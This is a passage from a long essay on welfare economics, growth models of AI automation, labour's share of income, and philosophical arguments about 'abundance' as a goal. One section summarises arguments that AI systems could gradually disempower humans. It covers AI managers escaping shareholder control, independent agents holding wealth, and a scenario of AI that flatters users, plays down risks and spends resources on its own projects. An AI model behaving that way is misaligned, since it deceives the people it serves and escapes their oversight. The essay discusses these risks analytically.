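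Hayek is right that a learned want can be as valuable as an innate one. But producers can also sell more without teaching people to enjoy the product more. Suppose a perfume costs $25 and would give Ana $10 worth of pleasure, so she doesn't buy it. One advertisement teaches her to appreciate the scent, which raises her pleasure to $30. She buys it and is $5 better off. A different advertisement leaves her pleasure at $10 but makes her ashamed of how she smells without the perfume. She would pay $20 to avoid that shame, so she will now pay up to $30 for the perfume. She buys it for $25, gets $10 of pleasure and is $15 worse off than before she saw the advertisement.

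The sales records are the same in both cases, with a willingness to pay of $30, a price of $25 and a surplus of $5. In the terms of the TikTok example, the first advertisement raised *U* and the second lowered *N*. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that producers have a general incentive to lower *N*. They give the example of iPhones showing messages from Android phones in green, which may increase sales by making it embarrassing not to have an iPhone. Competition between sellers, which Hayek relied on, does not obviously prevent this, because every seller can gain by making customers feel worse about going without its product.

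### Choices as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman offers economists a defence that can accommodate all these cases. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he argues that people's preferences are evidence of what would benefit them, but that satisfying a preference is not what makes someone better off. The evidence is good if people are trying to benefit themselves, know the relevant facts and judge well. An economist can therefore use willingness to pay without believing that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants.

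Hausman's view also covers choices that people make for someone else's sake. A woman who gives her brother a kidney may know that the operation will leave her worse off, so her choice is poor evidence of her own wellbeing, even though she has made no mistake. But treating choices as evidence of wellbeing requires some idea of what wellbeing is apart from choice. Hausman thinks that everyday knowledge, such as that people generally do better with health and friends, is enough for many purposes. Philosophers who still disagree about the experience machine may find this too simple, but an economist can usually value a medicine or a map without settling what wellbeing is.

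If choices are only evidence, a government may sometimes have reason to override them. This risks paternalism, which is interference with people's choices for their own good. Officials can misjudge what is good for others, and people differ. In the phone experiment, about 42% of participants did not want to change their phone use, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. The researchers estimate that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A compulsory daily limit for everyone would therefore restrict many people who have little to correct.

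Optional limits avoid much of this problem because people set their own. Allcott and colleagues also tested versions that let users extend a limit after waiting 2, 5 or 20 minutes. The wait gives a temptation time to pass but does not lock out someone who really needs the app. These limits help only people who recognise that they have a problem, and the participants slightly underestimated their future phone use.

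A personal time limit cannot get anyone out of a collective trap, because they would still miss out. People can sometimes coordinate instead. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, parents pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families from the same grade and school have signed, so that no child has to be the only one without a phone. A ban would solve the same problem on a larger scale, and it would hardly be paternalistic toward people who would pay for everyone to leave. But it would also take TikTok away from the 40% of users in the experiment who would not pay to get rid of it.

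Adaptive preferences pose the greatest danger of paternalism, because an official can dismiss any objection as just another adaptive preference. Offering people more options is safer than overruling them. A free clinic near Calcutta would not have required the widows to agree that they were ill, and any who preferred to stay at home could have done so.

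## Growth models: what an automated economy would produce, and for whom

Most people in the surveys and experiments described so far get their money by working. If machines could do all the work, wages might no longer give people much say over what firms produce. Growth models can show how such automation would affect output, wages and labour's share of national income. The rest of that income goes mainly to the owners of capital, which in these models includes robots and software.

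### When machines can do all the work

The results depend mainly on how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase machines per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review, cites evidence that the elasticity is at most 1 today. At that level, adding machines makes workers scarce enough that wages keep up with output, so labour's share of income doesn't fall.

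When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, labour's share of income falls as machines accumulate, but wages can still rise. Suppose the elasticity is 2 and labour's share starts at 60%, roughly the American figure. If capital grows 812-fold and the number of workers stays the same, output grows 144-fold. Labour's share falls to 5%, but wages grow 12-fold because people still do some things better than machines.

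If machines are perfect substitutes for people, total output is *A × K + B × L*, where *K* machines each produce *A* and *L* workers each produce *B*. As machines accumulate, the wage stays at *B* and labour's share of output falls towards zero. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once there is enough capital for everybody. Immigrants with different skills raise the total wages of the people already there, although some workers may earn less.

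A fixed supply of land can make wages fall as robots are added to the workforce. If natural resources such as land receive 5% of income and robots are perfect substitutes for people, each extra robot leaves less land per worker. With no other change, a thousandfold increase in the combined human and robot workforce would cut wages by about 29%, and a millionfold increase would halve them.

Better robots can also draw investment away from the equipment that people use. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, robots work alone in one sector and people work with equipment in another. Owners divide their capital so that it earns the same return in both. If a third of the income in the human sector goes to the owners of equipment, wages halve when robots become four times as productive.

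The table gives their long-run results for an economy that has automated production, assuming that new technology mainly makes machines more productive.

| How well machines replace people | Natural resources | Growth | Labour's share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well, but not perfectly | No limit | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Rise ever faster |
| Perfectly | No limit | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
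| Well, but not perfectly | Fixed supply | Settles at a higher rate | Falls to zero | May rise or fall |
| Perfectly | Fixed supply | Settles at a higher rate | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |

Growth could still be very fast. If natural resources receive 5% of income, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that automation would multiply the growth rate by about 13, raising it from 2% a year to roughly 27%. They doubt that resources will stop growth soon, since humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface.

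Automating research but not production has less certain effects. New ideas tend to get harder to find as technology advances. An estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors implies that automated research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from a third to half of the population growth rate. But returns to research have been much better in computer chips and software, so growth could explode if automated research mostly needs those. Automated researchers might also find ways to automate production.

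The equations show what would follow if each assumption held, and Trammell and Korinek do not estimate how likely any scenario is. But they argue that if machines that can do all work are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. As of 2025, they saw no acceleration in growth and only modest increases in capital's share of income, which other causes could easily explain.

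Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, questions whether owners would keep adding machines forever. He suggests that savers need a return of 3–5% a year after depreciation, and rapid progress makes equipment lose value quickly. If a robot earns 40% of its price in a year but a better model cuts its value by 38%, the owner is left with 2% and has little reason to buy another. Capital might then stop growing relative to labour, with its share at 60% or 70%.

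Albrecht is right that labour's share of income need not fall to zero, even if machines replace workers easily. But he accepts that robots building robots would make replacements cheaper, which would keep investment attractive for longer. And if capital's share did settle at 70%, labour's share would still have halved to 30%.

### What stays scarce

These models mostly treat consumption as a single good, which hides the possibility that people will want some things precisely because a human provides them. Trammell explores this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. He imagines that everyone's utility is

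10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*)

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* is the quantity of human services, such as live concerts. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of utility and human services can provide at most 1.

In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the utility of one more unit, which is 10e^−*K* for machine-made goods and e^−*L* for human services. Spending on each is its price times its quantity. The table shows what happens when *L* stays at 1 and machine-made goods become more plentiful.

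| Machine-made goods per person | Total utility | Human services' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.95 | 9% |
| 2 | 9.28 | 12% |
| 5 | 10.57 | 52% |
| 10 | 10.63 | 99% |

In the last row, people spend 99% of their money on services that provide only about 6% of their utility. They have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing, so its price is close to zero.

Human labour is also a luxury in this example. When there are five units of machine-made goods per person, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys no human services, while the very rich spend about five-sixths of their money on them. Standard growth models usually leave out this effect because they use homothetic preferences, which rule out luxuries.

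Trammell nonetheless expects labour's share to approach zero, and gives several reasons in the Forethought essay. Things other than labour will also stay scarce, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products. In the United States, mining alone accounts for 1.2% of GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation account for less than 0.6%.

Some machine-made services also keep their value because people use them against each other. If both sides in a lawsuit double their use of AI lawyers, neither gains an advantage, but a side that then cut back alone would be at a disadvantage. Spending on armies, cybersecurity and marketing can work the same way. If each doubling of the supply of such a service halves its price, its share of spending doesn't fall, however plentiful it becomes.

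Consuming human services also takes time. Trammell illustrates this by changing the utility function to (1 − *L*) × *N* × (1 − e^−*K*) + *L*, where *L* is now the fraction of time spent on human services and *N* is the quality of machine-made ones. If *N* × (1 − e^−*K*) is 3, people give up three times as much enjoyment as they gain by spending an hour at a human concert, so nobody would go even if the tickets were free. He expects most passengers to eventually feel this way about taxis with human drivers.

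His most general reason is that people keep inventing things. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly all their income on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of total spending, largely because people invented cars, phones and other goods that no number of horses could replace. AI could invent new goods much faster. Forethought's essay also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Labour's share of income in the United States has fallen anyway, because new technology has created more uses for capital.

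Trammell's equations show what would happen if preferences had a given form, but not which form future preferences will take. He concedes that people pay more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, and that perhaps no amount of effort could produce entertainment they prefer to human sport.

### The case for human services

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas is more optimistic about work. He expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he defined this as goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. The sector could include teachers, nurses and therapists as well as artists.

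Imas gives the example of farming. As it became more productive, food became cheap and people bought other things, so the share of American workers in agriculture fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% today. He cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that attributes more than 75% of such shifts between sectors to people wanting different things as they get richer, and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

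Imas's own experiments suggest why some of the new spending might go to humans. In one, people's willingness to pay for a product roughly doubled when they learned that others, picked at random, could not have it. In another, people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy rather than one of many, but an AI-generated print only 21% more. Imas concludes that products made with AI feel easy to reproduce, even when only one copy exists.

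The experiments support the idea that people prefer human work. But demand for exclusivity is partly positional, meaning that some of an item's value comes from other people not having it. Extra spending on portraits could therefore create jobs for painters without making everybody better off to the same extent.

It is also hard to tell how much of today's spending on teachers and nurses reflects a wish for human contact, because machines cannot yet do those jobs equally well. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell adds that what rich people buy now is a poor predictor of what everyone will buy later. Rich people have probably spent more on artisans since the Dark Ages, and societies have since become hundreds of times richer, but most of the extra spending has gone to new inventions.

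Imas and Trammell disagree less than they first appear to. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall and claims only that it will remain substantial. Trammell allows that it could settle at a low level, perhaps below 5%, instead of reaching zero. For people who live on wages, the difference between 5% and zero may matter less than what happens to the other 95%.

### How production could stop following most people's wants

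Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies serve people largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. They expect AI to weaken both ties through a series of steps:

1. Firms need workers, so they pay wages, which give most people money to spend.
2. Firms want that money, so they produce coffee, housing and other things that people will buy.
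3. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most tasks, and firms that keep human workers lose business to rivals that don't.
4. Wages make up less of national income, so households account for less of total spending. Firms earn more by supplying other buyers, such as companies that build data centres.
5. People also lose other kinds of influence. A strike achieves little when AI can do the strikers' jobs, and a harmful company no longer has to persuade anyone to work for it.

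No single firm has to want this outcome. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to change in a similar way, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to look after its citizens than one that depends on their work. That would make redistribution a less reliable replacement for lost wages.

If spending shifts from wage earners to owners of capital, production could shift towards what the owners want. Suppose 90 people live on wages and 10 owners live on income from capital. The wage earners' share of all spending falls from 60% to 5%, as in the earlier example with an elasticity of 2. An ideal market maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, and with logarithmic utility each person's weight is proportional to what they spend. Each owner's weight is therefore 6 times a wage earner's at the start and 171 times at the end.

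Now suppose a laboratory can develop only one of two medicines. Each wage earner would pay 1% of their budget for the first, and each owner would pay 1% of theirs for the second. At the start, the first medicine would bring in 0.6% of total spending and the second 0.4%, so the laboratory develops the one for wage earners. At the end, the figures are 0.05% and 0.95%, so it develops the one for owners, even though nobody's illness has changed and the first medicine would still help nine times as many people.

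The wage earners in the example still become richer. Their wages grow 12-fold, so they would pay 12 times as much for their medicine as before, and a second laboratory might find it worth developing. Land is different, because its supply is fixed. If everybody spends the same fraction of their budget on land, the wage earners' share of it falls from 60% to 5%, however rich they become.

Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities. They struggle either because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because firms stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need.

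The change in the laboratory's choice follows from the spending shares, but the fall in the 90 people's share to 5% is an assumption, and it requires that they own no capital and receive no transfers. Humans still do all the spending in this example, because the other 95% belongs to the 10 owners. Kulveit and colleagues go further and suggest that humans as a whole could lose control to AI systems.

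### Whether owning the machines would be enough

Tom Davidson disputes that further claim in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly make more computing power. Governments could also tax AI wages and give the money to people.

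Davidson therefore expects economic power to end up with a few humans rather than with none. He accepts that this could happen without anybody seizing power, because most people's work would lose its value. But he doubts that the few people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let competition disempower them too, especially if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. Assuming that developers can make AI do what people want, he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that does not do what people want. He describes his notes as very rough.

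The essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that capital owners may not keep their position. When the Industrial Revolution began, aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the land, then the main form of capital. Within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, even in countries where the change was peaceful. Most of the growth came from factories, railways and other new businesses, and much of the wealth went to the people who built them.

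Investors may not be able to avoid this by buying a share of everything, because index funds mainly hold companies that are already large, and even today nobody can buy a share of every new start-up. The essay adds that shareholders have limited control over managers, who know more about the business. If the managers were AI systems that thought faster and knew more than the shareholders, shareholders might have even less control.

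It also argues that small losses would compound. If human owners lose 1% of their share of the economy to AI systems in each round of growth, they still have 82% of their original share after 20 rounds. If they lose half each time, they have about 3% after five. The argument depends on how much they lose in each round. The history of the aristocracy gives little guidance on this, because the industrialists who gained from its decline were also human.

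One reader of the essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* comments that the comparison with aristocrats fails if AI systems reliably serve their owners. It would be as if the aristocrats had employed industrialists and workers who wanted only to make them richer. Davidson adds that competition may reward owners who leave their AI systems unsupervised, but does not require them to let the systems keep the profits. According to the essay, there is little economic reason to build fully independent AI agents, but accidents, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy could produce them anyway.

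The history of the aristocracy is good evidence that today's owners could lose out to new ones. It is weaker evidence that humans as a group would lose out, because that would also require AI systems that control wealth and use it for their own ends. Davidson describes a scenario in which companies might sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down the risks, while people gradually come to accept that the systems spend resources on their own projects. He considers this perhaps plausible but is not convinced.

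### What human owners would buy

If humans kept control, AI that did what its owners wanted would make them richer but not necessarily more generous. People today spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends. In 2019, gifts and charity made up only about 3% of a typical American household's spending, although Americans are many times richer than their ancestors. An automated economy might therefore mostly supply its owners with better homes, travel and entertainment, even if many of them thought they should do more for others, just as many people today dislike animal suffering but still eat meat.

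Private consumption can make people happy, so this would be less of a problem if everyone owned a reasonable share of the capital. But in the worked case, only 10 people own any. If they gave 3% of their spending to the other 90, the share going to those 90 would rise from 5% to about 8%.

People might give more away if they ran out of things to buy for themselves. The Forethought essay adds philanthropy to the utility function and assumes that, unlike private consumption, it never becomes less satisfying. Suppose each unit of goods an owner gives away always adds 0.01 to her utility, while each unit she keeps adds less than the one before, as in the earlier formula. She will keep the first 6.9 units and give away the rest. With 5 units she gives nothing, with 10 she gives 31%, and with 100 she gives 93%. Low giving today would then be a poor guide to how much very rich owners would give.

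That result depends on private wants having a limit, and they may not have one. Owners might compete for status indefinitely, or AI might keep inventing new things for them to want. Trammell relies on a steady supply of such inventions when he predicts that labour's share will fall. If he is right about them, owners may never reach the point where they would rather give their money away.

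## Philosophical arguments: whether abundance can be an objective

Growth models can describe an economy in which machines make nearly everything, but they do not show whether such an economy would be worth aiming for. People usually call that goal abundance. The word is much older than AI, and people use it to mean at least five different things.

### How people use the word

In *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), Marx saw abundance as a condition for distributing goods according to need. In the first phase of communism, workers would receive certificates for their hours of work, after deductions for things such as new machinery, schools and people unable to work. They would exchange these certificates for goods that had taken the same number of hours to make. Marx thought this rule was defective because a worker with several children would get no more than a childless one who worked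 the same hours. Only later, when the "springs of co-operative wealth flow more abundantly", could society distribute goods "to each according to his needs".

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that ordinary economic growth would make living standards in the leading countries four to eight times as high within a century. He also thought abundance had an end point, which people would reach when they had satisfied their absolute needs. People feel these needs whatever their neighbours have, whereas they feel relative needs only because satisfying them puts them ahead of others. Relative needs may have no limit, but Keynes thought people could soon satisfy the absolute ones and would then rather spend their energy on something other than getting richer.

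The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson turned "abundance" into a political slogan with their 2025 book *Abundance*, which blames American shortages of housing and clean energy largely on rules that stop people building. Simon & Schuster's page for the book quotes their thesis that Americans must "build and invent more of what we need". According to SuperSummary's study guide, they define abundance as "enough of what we need to create lives better than what we have had", so they don't mean a house full of consumer goods.

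Tesla has made abundance its mission. Its *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) promises "sustainable abundance", says that "Growth is infinite" and anticipates "the elimination of scarcity". Electrek (2025) reports that Elon Musk announced on Christmas Eve that year that "amazing" would replace "sustainable", and complains that Tesla has moved from a tangible climate goal to a loose economic one. Tesla's web page *Building a World of Amazing Abundance* still reports how many tonnes of carbon dioxide the company's products kept out of the air in 2023, but it gives no such figure for abundance.

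Musk makes even larger promises for AI. In July 2026 he predicted that by 2036 robots and AI would produce more than anyone could consume, so money would no longer matter (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). He also claimed that superintelligence "will saturate all human needs" and could build anyone a castle as a side project, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity*.

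Sam Altman has been more careful. In November he said that costs could fall "in almost every way, except, you know, atoms are still atoms", according to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026), and named energy as the challenge he faces. A month later he described a different kind of abundance, in which anyone who has a good idea and learns to work with AI can build it, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

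Jason Hickel, a critic of economic growth, uses "abundance" to describe nearly the opposite of Tesla's plan. Prospect quotes his hope for an economy that is "smaller and yet nonetheless much more abundant". He reasons that universal healthcare, shared resources and less waste would leave people needing less.

### Five definitions and four tests

These uses fall under five definitions, though most of the speakers draw on more than one:

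- high output per person, as in Tesla's infinite growth and Keynes's eightfold rise
- cheap necessities, as in Altman's falling costs
- capacity to build, as in Klein and Thompson's thesis and Altman's December speech
- the end of scarcity, as in Musk's world without money
- enough for everyone, as in Marx's principle, Hickel's smaller economy and Klein and Thompson's formal definition

An objective has to rank outcomes, or nobody can use it to choose between them. It also has to be measurable if people want to know whether they are making progress. If it is an end state, it has to be reachable, and if it is the final goal, achieving it has to be good in itself.

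| Definition | Does it rank any two outcomes? | Can anyone measure it? | Can a society reach it? | Is it good in itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High output per person | Yes, using prices as weights | Yes, with the faults of real GDP | There is no finishing line | No |
| Cheap necessities | Yes, for a fixed basket | Yes, in hours of work | Yes, if land and energy allow | No |
| Capacity to build | Only for a given kind of project | Partly, by cost and delay | Yes | No |
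| The end of scarcity | No, it only separates one ideal from everything else | Hardly | No, if taken literally | Disputed |
| Enough for everyone | Yes, for a fixed basket, with ties | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

Necessities can become harder to afford even as their prices fall. Suppose a year's food, rent, heating and medical care cost $20,000, and a worker earns $20 an hour. The basket takes 1,000 hours of work. If automation halves its price but cuts the wage to $5, the same basket takes 2,000 hours, and somebody who has lost their job has no wage to buy it with. Forecasting what people can afford therefore requires forecasting their incomes as well as prices.

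Capacity to build is easier to judge for one kind of project than across several. *The Trouble with Abundance*, an essay in Social Europe by the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel, repeats Klein and Thompson's comparison of railways. California has spent about $14.4 billion over 17 years on a high-speed line and has 60 miles of track, while China built more than 23,000 miles in the same period. This shows that China is better than California at building railways, but it doesn't provide a way to rank a country that is good at building railways against one that is good at building hospitals. A country can also use its capacity to build things that nobody needs.

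Ending scarcity fails as a literal target because, to an economist, a good is scarce whenever having more of it means giving up something else. Superintelligence might build everyone a castle, but only one castle can stand on a given hill, and such positional goods stay scarce by definition. Tesla describes time as "our most limited resource" in its plan, a few lines before promising to eliminate scarcity. Musk may mean only that machines could meet everyone's absolute needs, but then his goal is for everyone to have enough, and he has to say what counts as enough.

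### Why "more of everything" gives no ranking

Most people who call for abundance want more of every good, so they do not expect to choose between them. Suppose a town has 60 hectares of spare land, and each hectare can hold 30 homes or become a park. One plan has 1,200 homes and 20 hectares of park, and another has 600 homes and 40 hectares. Neither plan offers more of everything, so a council with that objective has no reason to prefer one to the other. The objective can rule out waste, such as building 600 homes and leaving 20 hectares derelict, but it can't settle how to split the land between homes and park.

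If better technology lets builders fit 60 homes on a hectare, the town can have 1,200 homes and 40 hectares of park, which is at least as much of each as in either of the old plans. Tesla's claim that growth in one area "does not require decline in another" is true of improvements like this. But the town could now also have 2,400 homes and 20 hectares of park, so it still has to choose between homes and park, though with better options.

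Data centres are a practical example of this choice. According to The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, Musk's company xAI started running one in Memphis without going through the permit process, and its fumes spread over a community whose air was already polluted. Anyone who wants both more computing and cleaner air has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, or set a limit on the pollution.

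Some trade-offs would remain even if nothing physical were scarce. In *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, Kirgis (2026) starts from the economist Herbert Simon's remark that information consumes its recipients' attention, so a wealth of information makes attention scarce. Kirgis suggests that AI will have similar effects. For example, if an answer is always available, students may rarely struggle with a problem long enough to learn from it. This is a conjecture, but the reasoning is sound for anything that takes up people's time.

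"Everyone can afford this basket" works better as an objective. Suppose five households have yearly incomes of $10,000, $18,000, $25,000, $40,000 and $107,000, and the basket costs $20,000. Two of them can't afford it. The government can either raise the richest household's income by $50,000 or reform building rules to cut the basket's cost to $17,000. The first policy adds more to output, even counting the $3,000 each household would save under the second. But it leaves two households unable to afford the basket, compared with one under the reform.

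Most of the value judgement is in choosing what goes into the basket. If it includes a park within walking distance, the town above might prefer the plan with fewer homes. Still, voters can read and argue about a list of contents more easily than the weights inside a price index.

Counting households also invites the kind of gaming that Goodhart's law predicts. In the example, an official could take $2,000 from the poorest household and give it to the next poorest. The number who can't afford the basket would fall from two to one, even though the poorest household would be poorer. In 1984, the economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed squaring each household's shortfall before adding, so that deep poverty counts for more. With shortfalls in thousands of dollars, the total would rise from 10² + 2² = 104 to 12² = 144, so the transfer would count as making poverty worse.

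Once every household can afford the basket, the measure stays the same however much richer some people become. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt would not have seen this as a flaw. He argued in 1987 that what matters morally about distribution is whether everyone has enough, and that inequality is not bad in itself. His critics answer that any threshold for "enough" is arbitrary, and that a society where everyone just reaches it may still be deeply unfair.

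### Goods as means

Aristotle gave the oldest objection to treating abundance, under any of these definitions, as the final goal. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argued that wealth cannot be the good we are looking for, because we want it only for the sake of something else, just as we want medicine for the sake of health.

Amartya Sen proposed that governments judge a society by its people's capabilities, and treat goods as one of several things that affect them. Sen uses "functionings" for the things a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished or taking part in local life. A person's capability is the range of functionings open to them. In Sen's example, a starving person and a person who is fasting may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat.

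Two people who can afford the same basket of goods may be able to do very different things with it. Suppose the basket includes a bus pass, but the town's buses have steps. A resident who uses a wheelchair has the same pass as her neighbour but can't use it to get to work. Marx made a similar point about the worker with several children, and making the basket cheaper for everyone solves neither problem.

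Capabilities are harder to use as an objective. Sen refused to fix a list of them or say how much each should count, because he thought the public should decide that by debate. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a list of ten, but she did not want governments to trade one off against another. Neither approach therefore settles whether a policy that improves health but worsens schooling is an improvement overall, which is also the difficulty with the UN's dashboard.

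John Rawls gave the best reason for making means a public goal. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he argued that citizens of a free society will always disagree about what makes a life good. One may be saving for a pilgrimage, while her neighbour thinks religion is a mistake and wants to sail. If a government aimed at the good life, it would have to take sides. It can avoid this by giving both things that are useful for almost any plan, which Rawls called primary goods. He listed rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions that let people respect themselves.

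Sen objected that Rawls had made the bus-pass mistake, because people need different amounts of primary goods to achieve the same things. Rawls replied that his account began with citizens whose abilities fall within a normal range, and that laws on health care could deal with illness and disability separately. In practice, the two views can lead to similar policies. If the wheelchair user needs $6,000 a year for accessible taxis, a government can set the cost of her basket at $26,000 and her neighbour's at $20,000, without deciding where either of them ought to travel.

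Rawls's argument gives only limited support to abundance as an objective, though. Income is only one item on his list, and he would not let a government restrict basic liberties to produce more of it. He judged inequalities by how they affect the worst-off group, so an economy that made its owners a thousand times richer and did nothing for anyone else would be no better by his standard. He also denied that a just society needs great wealth. He thought each generation should save enough to establish and maintain fair institutions, and that beyond some point more wealth is likely to be a distraction.

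### Plenty without purpose

Keynes worried that solving the economic problem would deprive people of their traditional purpose, because he thought evolution had shaped them to struggle for subsistence. Mankind would then face what he called its permanent problem, how to use freedom from economic cares to live "wisely and agreeably and well". He thought of this change "with dread". He saw the idle rich as the "advance guard" of everybody else, and he thought most of them had failed to live well. As an example, he gave well-off wives who no longer had to cook or mend but could find nothing more amusing to do.

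Keynes proposed sharing out the remaining work in 15-hour weeks, which he thought would satisfy most people's urge to be useful. He also expected ordinary people to make better use of leisure than the rich had, once they had some practice.

Nick Bostrom takes the worry further in *Deep Utopia* (2024) by asking what people would do if technology could achieve any practical aim better than they could. If people lost only paid work, they could still keep fit, bring up their children or decorate a house. But with such technology, a pill might give the benefits of exercise, and a robot might look after a child better than its parents do. Parents who carried on anyway would know that their effort was unnecessary, or even that the child would be better off without it.

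Bostrom thinks much would survive. Neither pleasure nor the appreciation of beauty depends on being useful. People could enjoy activities for their own sake and set themselves goals that rule out help, as climbers do when they walk up a mountain that has a cable car. Some purposes also need a particular person. If a dying friend asks you to visit, no machine can go in your place. The book explores an extreme case, which Bostrom does not predict will happen. Musk said in September that jobs would evolve and not disappear, according to The Free Press Journal.

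Brink Lindsey thinks rich countries have already reached Keynes's permanent problem. In an essay for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, he writes that they have largely overcome hunger and drudgery, and that their main problem with food is now too much of it. But he doesn't think this abundance has made people flourish. People lose hours to their phones, students get chatbots to do their homework, and most adults can enjoy their comforts only by spending decades in jobs they would never do unpaid.

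Lindsey wants cheap housing, energy, transport and healthcare because lower living costs could let people leave those jobs. Suppose someone starts work at 20, lives to 85, earns $50,000 a year after tax and spends $30,000. Ignoring interest, she has to work for 39 years. If the cost of her way of life falls to $15,000, she can retire after 19 and a half years, before she turns 40. This works only if her wage holds up and she doesn't spend the savings on new things, as people mostly have so far. Living standards in Britain and America have risen about as much as Keynes predicted, but full-time work is still normal.

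People might also spend their free time on the phones that Lindsey deplores. Blank and colleagues estimated that households used the time ChatGPT saved them mainly for leisure browsing. Lindsey accepts that cheap goods alone would not be enough, and hopes for social movements that encourage people to live with less paid work.

Others regard the fear of idleness as a rich person's problem. Bertrand Russell, who argued for a four-hour working day in *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), wrote that the idea of leisure for the poor had always shocked the rich. He remembered an old duchess asking what the poor wanted with holidays. Someone who cleans offices at four in the morning would probably accept the risk of idleness. Keynes's examples also fit this view, because the wives he described had few respectable occupations open to them as well as no reason to work.

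Research on unemployment supports both sides. When the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that the unemployed borrowed fewer library books than before, even though they had far more time to read. But they had also lost their income and their standing. In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb separated these causes by following long-term unemployed Germans into retirement. Their life satisfaction rose when they retired, although their daily lives hardly changed. This suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to do what others expect, and would shrink if nobody expected people to have jobs.

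The argument about purpose is therefore mainly an objection to treating the end of scarcity as paradise. It is a poor reason to withhold the basket from people who still lack it. Marx, by contrast, hoped that in the later phase of communism work itself would become "life's prime want", so people would keep producing without needing a wage.

### Who owns it and who decides

Marx also raised the most persistent objection to promises of plenty. He thought it a mistake to discuss how consumer goods are shared out without discussing who owns the means of producing them, because ownership largely determines who gets the goods. By this argument, a forecast that robots will make enough for everyone is incomplete unless it includes who will own the robots.

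Musk's forecasts are incomplete in this way. He promises a "universal extremely high income", but IBTimes UK points out that his reported remarks include no way of funding or distributing it. The investor Vinod Khosla, who shares much of Musk's optimism about the technology, replied that money would stop mattering in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance", according to Lichtenberg.

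Keynes forecast a 15-hour week, which has not arrived. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes this to the well-off taking most of the gains in productivity after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. That can't be the whole explanation, since many people with high incomes also work long hours, but it explains why some people could not afford to work less.

Marx overstated the link between ownership and consumption. Western European countries tax private firms to fund pensions, schools and hospitals, which changes how consumption is distributed without changing who owns the firms. Such taxes require a government willing and able to collect them. As Kulveit and colleagues argue, an automated economy could make governments less willing to do so.

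In *The Abundance Debate We're Not Having*, Farrell reads Klein and Thompson as proposing to expand supply instead of fighting over who gets what, because they see scarcity as driving political conflict. Housing shows why this is sensible but not always enough. If 100 families compete for 90 homes, ten go without, and giving poor families money only changes which ten. Building ten more homes makes room for everyone, but if rich families then buy 15 of the 100 homes as holiday houses, 15 families go without. A city that wants every family housed has to track both the number of homes and who gets them.

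Power also affects what a country builds. The New Republic argues that Americans' supposed inability to build doesn't extend to data centres, which large companies build quickly, often against neighbours' wishes. Residents fight these projects through public meetings, air quality rules and lawsuits, the same procedures that supporters of abundance often call bottlenecks. The magazine adds that much of the abundance movement's money comes from people with interests in technology. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, provided half of one $120 million fund.

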